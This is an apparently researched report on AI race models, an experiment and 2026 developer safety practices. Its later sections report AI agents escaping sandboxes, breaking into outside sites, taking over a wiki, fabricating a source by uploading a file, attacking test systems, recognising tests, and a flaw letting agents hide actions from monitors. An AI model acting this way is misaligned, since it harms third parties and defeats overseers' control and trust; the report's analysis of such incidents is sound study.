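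Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Knowing a rival's capability increases risk if a developer can only use that knowledge to decide how much safety work to skip, but it can reduce risk if developers use it to check that their rivals are holding back.

Faster progress in safety also makes it easier to hold back. If the speed of safety progress, *g*, rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the same example, the two cutoffs for *λ* fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5, so an agreement becomes possible at a *λ* of 0.4. Shared lessons from failures might raise *g*, although *g* is an assumed input to the model.

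### More developers and less safety

Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI despite acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe, which would harm them both. Standard investment theory predicts that such uncertainty would make them wait.

How careful developers are may depend partly on how many competitors they have. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance of a catastrophe if it succeeds.

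Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Similarly, in Armstrong's model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 38% to 75% when *µ* is 1, enmity is 0.8 and nobody's capability is known.

Above a critical number of firms, they also race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it can make the result safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. These are theoretical results about incentives, so we can't tell from them which side of the critical number today's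 industry is on.

### Three developers in a risky race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up a race. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers uses a fixed 5% of its computing for safety research and decides what share to use for improving its models. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three.

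One developer also wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it. In Gan's main scenario, a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with a third if all three are level.

A developer will accept another month's delay only if this reduces the risk by enough. Gan measures this in cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when the risk is small. The minimum reduction is

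*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With three developers, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the minimum is about 8.3% a month. If the industry set one limit for all three, it would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

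| Scenario | Computing spent on improving models | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

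The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three racing developers would use half their computing for research. These figures are not forecasts, and the model can't show that competition causes developers to race this fast, because Gan assumed that speed when he chose *κ*.

The share of the danger that Gan attributes to competition for the prize also depends on the order of his calculation. If he removes that competition first, this closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common limit. If he first makes each developer count the full danger it creates, removing competition closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the race starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

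Gan's results on safety research are more useful for judging what developers gain from each other's lessons. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their original speed. But they respond by raising the share of their computing spent on improving models from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. By going faster, they lose about a quarter of the benefit, and up to a third when the improvement in safety research is larger.

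One developer slowing down alone also reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common limit does. If one developer cuts its research to the level of the common limit, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the drop when all three slow down.

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about capability spillover. Gan argues that if all three developers published every discovery immediately, they would slow to a common limit. None could get ahead by working faster, and each would have to consider the full danger of its research because that research would advance everyone's models at once. In Armstrong's model, two evenly matched teams choose no safety because either can win by skimping on it.

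The effect of spillover therefore depends on whether a developer can still get ahead by rushing. It can, because real spillover is partial and takes months. Spillover shrinks the lead but leaves it worth competing for, so the real situation is closer to Armstrong's case than to Gan's ideal. Gan accepts that real releases fall short of this ideal because developers publish late, keep some research private and face foreign rivals that can use what they publish.

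### An online race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Their main analysis covers 338 people, whose average age was 28.5 and 44% of whom were South African.

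The researchers put the players in pairs, with each representing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and position. They earned points each round, worth 2p each:

| Player's choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

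The game lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

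A small lead greatly increased a player's expected score. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a player who also always chose Safe would earn 59 points. A player who chose Unsafe once would win the prize and could expect about 99 points, even in the 90% group, because the chance of a setback would be only 10%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. They found no evidence for either prediction. From the second round onwards, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than each of the other groups.

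The claim in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponents. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe as when the opponent had also chosen Safe. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

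The effect of falling behind is less clear, because it depends on what the players had just done. The researchers' most detailed model gives these estimates:

| Previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe, for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | Multiplied by 1.34 |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | Multiplied by 1.08 |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | Multiplied by 0.84 |
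| Both chose Unsafe | Multiplied by 0.81 |

After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. A player with a 50% chance of switching when level would have about a 57% chance when one step behind. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the model without players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.11). After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. Players chose Unsafe in 58% of rounds, so this reversed pattern probably applied to more decisions than the pattern in the title.

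Falling behind could still have a larger effect than these figures suggest. Players who like taking risks tend to get ahead and then keep taking them, which could hide the pressure on those behind to take risks too. The researchers warn that their estimates are associations and do not show what caused each choice.

### What can a small game show about companies?

The experiment shows that many people will choose a risky option in a race, even when they could lose everything they have won. It also suggests that people match a rival's risky behaviour. If company executives do the same, one developer cutting corners could lead others to do so, even if none of them likes taking risks.

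But the experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. The unsafe choice also paid more each round, regardless of who won the race. A fairer test would include people who played alone with the same payments and risks.

The rules may also have made risk more attractive to players who were behind. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player far behind who chose Unsafe risked one only if they caught up, whereas a real company can cause a serious accident while in last place. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, so the game provides little evidence about shared hazards.

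The players also stood to win or lose only £2, while a developer could come to dominate an industry or lose the whole company, and it is hard to say whether larger stakes would make people more careful or less. Companies also have boards, employees, customers and regulators who may object to a risky decision. Their executives don't know the exact probability of a disaster, whereas the players could see it on their screens. The game is better evidence that such pressures can exist than of how strong they are at OpenAI or Google.

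### Does safety always slow a developer down?

In all these models, going faster is more dangerous, at least beyond some point. Armstrong and colleagues, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, also assume that any increase in safety reduces speed. A reader commenting on the Armstrong model under *AI arms race* on the forum LessWrong objected that developers may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world.

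OpenAI lost time in 2026 because it had to pause training after its agents escaped their limits. Better containment would have taken some effort beforehand but might have saved weeks later.

A small change to Armstrong's model shows why this matters. Suppose a team loses nothing by adopting the first 0.3 of safety, because it prevents failed tests and lost customers, and only safety beyond that slows the team down. No team then gains by going below 0.3, so two evenly matched teams will choose 0.3 instead of 0. A team with a lead of 0.2 can choose 0.5 instead of 0.25, because its rival can't go fast enough to overtake.

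Developers in a close race would still have a reason to neglect precautions that don't save them time. Precautions against a rare catastrophe might never save time, because a developer that skips them will usually avoid the catastrophe anyway. A close race should therefore weaken those precautions more than it weakens everyday reliability. Learning from rivals' failures would help most if it showed developers that a precaution they thought would slow them down actually saves time.

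### How much does the winner take?

Developers have less reason to skimp on safety if second place is also worth having. In Armstrong's model, enmity below 1 partly allows for this, since a team still gets something when a rival succeeds. In Gan's model, every surviving developer gets a basic value as well as the chance of a prize. If the prize makes up a quarter of the total value instead of half, and nothing else changes, racing developers use about 8% of their computing for research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

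The experiment was much closer to winner-takes-all than today's AI market is. In an average game, a player could earn at most about 22 points from the rounds themselves, compared with 100 for winning. By contrast, several frontier developers earn large revenues at once, and the lead changes often. But they may expect the market to change. A company that believes the first developer to automate AI research will gain a permanent advantage has a reason to race now, even if it would be comfortable in second place today.

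Developers could make winning less valuable by agreeing to a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong's model. If the losers value those causes more than they value a rival's profits, they lose less when the rival wins.

Suppose the winner gives away half its profits, and each company considers this use of the money 40% as bad as a disaster. In the formula, enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect on safety as enmity of 0.5 would if the winner kept all its profits. A leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.25, and one with a lead of 0.6 chooses complete safety.

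Bova and colleagues find that joining would benefit companies in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. They suggest having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up profits alone. Making sure the winner paid would be harder, since a company with such large profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

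## How have developers changed their safety practices when rivals were close?

Models of AI races predict that developers with close rivals will take less care. Since 2023, real companies have taken more care in some ways and less in others. They copied one another's written safety policies, which raised standards at least on paper, but OpenAI and Anthropic later allowed themselves to do less if their rivals were close or careless. In 2026 both companies also paused some of their most valuable work for days or weeks at a time, mainly because of their own incidents, but neither stopped developing more capable models.

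### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, it might require certain protections before the release of a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. METR, which later agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

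METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and how the company will update the policy. Fewer include promises that could be expensive to keep. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to trying not to underestimate a model's abilities during testing.

| Company | Elements (of nine) | Missing |
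|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting release, testing for full abilities |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, testing for full abilities, timing of tests |
| Naver | 5 | Danger thresholds, protection against theft of the model, halting development, testing for full abilities |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Danger thresholds, halting release, testing for full abilities, timing of tests |
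| Cohere | 4 | Danger thresholds, halting release, halting development, testing for full abilities, timing of tests |

Policies that contain the same element can differ a lot in strictness. Meta says it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it can't reduce the risk. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The policies also cover different dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include AI that speeds up AI research, but Meta does not. Cohere concentrates on more ordinary harms, such as malware and discriminatory answers.

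Some details are similar enough to suggest copying. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold at models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological or chemical weapon. The two companies may also have arrived at this threshold by consulting the same experts.

### Imitation, a summit and the law

Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did and before the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the summit, so the company may have had the summit in mind. Both companies could also have taken the idea from METR rather than from Anthropic.

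At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The frameworks were due in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. This timing suggests they were responding more to the summit than to each other. But by the end of the year, METR counted only twelve frameworks from the twenty companies. None came from a Chinese developer, although Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had signed at Seoul.

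Regulation has since made imitation even harder to detect, because a company that publishes its first safety framework now may be obeying the law rather than copying a rival. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The European Union's code of practice asks the companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

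Imitation probably explains the form of these policies better than it explains why companies wrote them. A company that had to publish something by February 2025 could more easily adapt Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy than invent its own.

Developers can also copy a policy more easily than the habits that make it work. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework, resigned in October 2026. In a resignation essay that thezvi quotes at length, he argued that the problem lies in the companies' culture, at a deeper level than specific rules or laws. As far as he knew, in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down.

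### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its framework, under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

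OpenAI's reasoning is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, they gain less from getting it from ChatGPT too, and strict safeguards mostly inconvenience honest customers. But in an accident, the fact that a rival's agents have also escaped doesn't reduce the harm done by OpenAI's own escaped agents.

Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 20% chance. With two careful developers, the chance of at least one accident is about 10%. If one becomes careless, it rises to 24%, and if the other follows, to 36%. The second developer to become careless adds almost as much risk as the first. These numbers are invented, but the incidents of 2026 were failures of this kind, caused by the developers' own models.

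Critics see OpenAI's clause as evidence that competition lowers standards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that no company wants to slow down first, because whenever one holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. She treats the clause as an example of a company writing this pressure into its rules.

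### Anthropic makes pausing depend on its lead

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its new policy made a pause depend on whether it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safety while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe.

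This is close to the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived from their model, in which a leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The condition is also hard to meet. The lead on Epoch AI's general index typically lasts about seven weeks, so Anthropic may rarely be far enough ahead to be required to pause.

Replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one has some merit. A company that would break an unconditional promise under pressure gives the public false comfort by making one, while a conditional promise at least shows what would have to change before the company would stop. But every developer can use the same argument to justify not pausing. OpenAI, Google and xAI could each believe they are more careful than whoever would overtake them. If they all reason this way, none of them will pause, even if each would be happy to pause along with the others.

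Anthropic's behaviour that spring fits the idea that a large lead lets a developer be more cautious. In April its Claude Mythos Preview model was months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused work on most new product features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a freeze of about a month on changes to the environments the company uses for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. During the freeze, the company found problems in more than 10% of those environments.

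Anthropic attributes these steps to its growing exposure to attack and to faults it had found in its own training. It does not say that its lead allowed it to take them. It also took them before OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so they can't be lessons from that incident.

### What stopped in the summer and autumn of 2026?

| Developer and date | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
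| OpenAI, July | Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet tools | Jobs that met new security rules | Decided job by job |
| OpenAI, July to August | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and tests | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, to August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and tests | Until 28 August |
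| Anthropic, July to August | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL environments | Other training | Several weeks for the RL environments, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Services for customers | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT‑6.1 Astra | Sale of GPT‑6 Astra | No new date announced that day |

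OpenAI had already suspended access to one model before it told the public about Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the model, which was trained for very long tasks, failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's tests had not caught these failures, so the company suspended access and used them to build new tests.

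The August pauses had two causes: the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays". The company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Staff are expected to stop the activity behind a top-priority alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, they had let the activity continue.

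OpenAI's post names no competitor and doesn't make the pause depend on what anyone else does. That is some evidence against the simplest racing models, in which a developer this close to its rivals would never stop voluntarily. But the pause was partial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the largest run had resumed, only some smaller experimental runs were still paused, and Astra was nearly ready for release.

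OpenAI also reported better behaviour from Astra. The company built a trap, based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of solving it. The older GPT‑5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may have recognised the trap, however, which makes its result less reassuring. Rodriguez writes that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

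### Did Anthropic copy OpenAI's pause?

On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training, making it the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026).

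Anthropic probably didn't follow OpenAI, although its announcement came later. It had stopped its cybersecurity tests in July, and its training pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August. Part of that pause may have been under way when the company said that no pause was necessary. That statement and the later announcement don't quite contradict each other, because Anthropic paused only the riskier environments, not the whole development of any model. OpenAI's announcement may have made it easier for Anthropic to mention its pause.

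Anthropic did copy OpenAI in strengthening its sandboxes. It moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and set unreleased models to look for ways out. It says that OpenAI's disclosure made clear that it should work on "hardening the sandbox itself". This is better evidence of learning from a rival than Anthropic's search of old records, because the company strengthened a defence that its own models had not breached in the incidents it reported in July, when somebody had left the connection open. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reason, but the company had little to gain by crediting OpenAI.

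News reports made the response to the summer's incidents look larger than it was. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the transfer of 150 engineers alongside the pauses, as part of Anthropic's security work. But according to Anthropic, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

Competition for staff may also have pushed both companies towards caution. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Rodriguez instead expects researchers to go to whichever company has the best model. Both pressures could be real, since some people join a developer to work at the frontier and leave if they think it is reckless.

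### The September pause and the release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI paused training again after 20 September, when one of its research models got limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed what they had found and resumed training on 1 October. It didn't publish its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, until 23 October, so for about three weeks a rival might have thought that training was still paused.

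The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses during an earlier pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

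OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT‑6.1 Astra is perhaps the strongest evidence that close competition doesn't always outweigh safety. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the new model was much better at completing tasks but also showed unauthorised behaviour, and that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns. OpenAI made the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when its existing model was roughly level with Anthropic's best. Releasing the stronger model might have given it a clear lead.

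OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another public break-in within three months of the Hugging Face one could have been very expensive. The shelved release is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that was pleasant to use but carried a small risk of catastrophe.

Meta also delayed a Muse model. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited safety and security concerns as the reason. This seems to conflict with PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, whose August headline presented Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. The two reports could both be true if they describe different models or different weeks.

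### The call to pace the frontier

In early September several insiders called for developers to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September (Pachocki, 2026) describing how early results had convinced him that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. He supported voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards were in place. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

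On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier". He called for international cooperation and for outside evaluators inside each company to report incidents and monitor its safety practices. He said Anthropic would accept evaluators without waiting for anyone else. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed shortly afterwards and promised to do the same. OpenAI also delayed its public share sale until 2027, citing safety.

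One leading company's promise to let evaluators in led its closest rival to promise the same within a day. No other case in this record shows pressure to improve safety working so fast. But letting evaluators in is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and neither company promised to delay training its next model. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's speed. Mark Chen, also of OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the company would not take itself far off the frontier. If both men meant what they said, OpenAI would slow down for safety, but not enough to fall far behind the frontier.

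OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research*, an extract from an earlier MIT Technology Review interview, describes Chen and Pachocki as sharing the job of keeping OpenAI ahead of rivals such as Google. But by autumn 2026, Pachocki was asking those rivals to slow down with him.

Zuckerberg disagreed with the call and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's delayed model, ETV Bharat reports. His case is that a company can slow down by itself when it finds a problem, as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all just done. Supporters of the call respond that these delays were short and came after something had gone wrong or a test had raised concerns. When OpenAI first slowed work on Astra, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk campaign group, said that "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" for people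 to stay in charge, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of pacing. Within a company, pacing means choosing safety over speed when they conflict. Across the industry, it means agreements that stop rivals from undercutting each other, which Anthropic wants to be lawful and verifiable. Competition law complicates such agreements, but Coxon was hopeful because he thought warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made them more viable between American developers.

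Companies can also ask governments to impose safety requirements on their rivals. OpenAI wants California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models during training and testing for signs of serious incidents. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring. The request can be both self-interested and sensible, because a law would remove the disadvantage of paying for monitoring alone and would also make careless rivals safer.

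### A common limit on capability

In November Pachocki proposed, more specifically, that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become and not cross them until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman endorsed the proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

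Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, developers take the same sum that they minimise in distillation, −Σ ln *p*, but for existing text. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives an average, *L*, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely next tokens. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, *L* was about 0.99 for GPT‑3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT‑4, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects new capabilities when *L* falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know which capabilities they will be.

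One advantage of perplexity is that a developer can measure it before training the model to be useful or to behave well in tests. But companies use different data, so their figures aren't comparable without a common sample. Later training can also make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures, with shared standards for testing and disclosure.

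A limit shared by all developers would answer the objection behind Anthropic's policy, because nobody could overtake a developer that stopped at the limit. The leader would still lose its lead while it waited. A follower four months behind would catch up in about four months, and the whole group would then be waiting at the limit. In Armstrong's model, evenly matched teams have the strongest reason to cut corners, so lifting the limit could be dangerous unless another replaced it.

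By late November there was no agreement between companies, and Exame noted that the essay announced no rule in force.

### Did rivals gain ground during the pauses?

OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, about half as long as a typical leader keeps its lead and about a fifth of a four-month catch-up lag. This is an upper estimate of the time a rival could have gained, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work in August and used the September pause to improve its defences. Anthropic paused some of its training in the same summer, which would have reduced how much ground OpenAI lost by stopping. When a failure alarms several developers at once, it can have some of the effect of an agreement to slow down.

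Some competitors, including Google and Moonshot, came closer that autumn. Google released Argon, and Meta released Wonder. Thezvi thought the two models might increase competition and complicate attempts to slow down, but that it was too early to judge them.

The pauses probably explain little of this. Companies begin training a model months before they release it, so Google and Meta must have started most of this work before OpenAI stopped anything. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with a model that Anthropic had already released. OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place in October, after the pauses, so stopping for a few weeks had not visibly hurt their position by then. The shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra could have a larger effect later.

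### Do leaders have better safety ratings than followers?

For the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, outside experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−.

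The companies nearest the frontier therefore did best, the opposite of what one would expect if leading meant taking more risks. But being ahead may not be what makes them careful, since the leaders are also rich and closely watched, and Anthropic's founders set out to build a safety-minded company before it led at anything. xAI got a D despite having one of the largest computing budgets in the industry.

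The grades are based mostly on what companies publish and say about their own practices, so they may underrate secretive companies and overrate more forthcoming ones. The institute that publishes the grades also campaigns for slower AI development, but the panel assigns them. METR's count of elements is narrower still, since it records whether a policy mentions something and not whether the company does it.

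Neither the index nor METR's count measures how often a company's models cause harm. Both predate the 2026 incidents, in which the two companies with the best grades reported some of the most serious failures. This may be because the grades missed something important, or because these companies had the most capable models, looked harder for failures and admitted more of them.

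## What keeps news of failures from reaching other developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic admitted to some of the most serious incidents of 2026, but often months after they happened. By then, a developer four months behind them may already have trained a model that can fail in the same way.

A developer may not notice its own failure. If it does, it may keep quiet because it fears lawsuits and losing customers, doesn't want to reveal its methods, or worries that talking to competitors is illegal. Some laws now require reports of serious incidents, but these go to governments, and rivals rarely see them. Rivals still learn mostly from what companies choose to publish and what outsiders discover.

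### Failures that outsiders found first

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for software developers that had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

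CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI had already known about the episode. The company said it had kept quiet because the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. OpenAI also acknowledged a break-in at RubyGems, a public store of software, only after others had reported it.

A developer can also overlook its own failures for a long time. When OpenAI asked an unreleased model for a list of large lakes, the model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates uploads of this kind to October and January, so OpenAI had missed this one for at least about four months.

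Mandatory reporting has contributed little so far. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that AI agents had attacked, government evaluators and the developers themselves. Several jurisdictions had reporting laws by then.

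### Lawsuits and lost customers

Suppose, for illustration, that admitting a failure costs a developer $10 million in lost sales and legal bills, while having someone else expose it costs $40 million. On average, keeping quiet is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Three measures could make the company more likely to disclose. Outsiders who look for incidents raise the chance of exposure, fines for hiding an incident increase the $40 million cost of being exposed, and legal protection for companies that come forward reduces the $10 million cost of admitting it.

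IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed both safe harbours, which would protect developers from liability arising from their reports, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A safe harbour has to cover only the report, because if it also covered the accident, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting it.

Fear of liability also affects what companies tell each other. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which developers share information, warns that they will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) therefore recommends keeping information sharing between developers separate from incident reporting to regulators.

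Australia is trying to make AI developers both more candid and more accountable. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in training broke into a section of a government health statistics website that held private files. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff check only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November the government said it would require developers to report incidents quickly and would create a regulator to enforce this.

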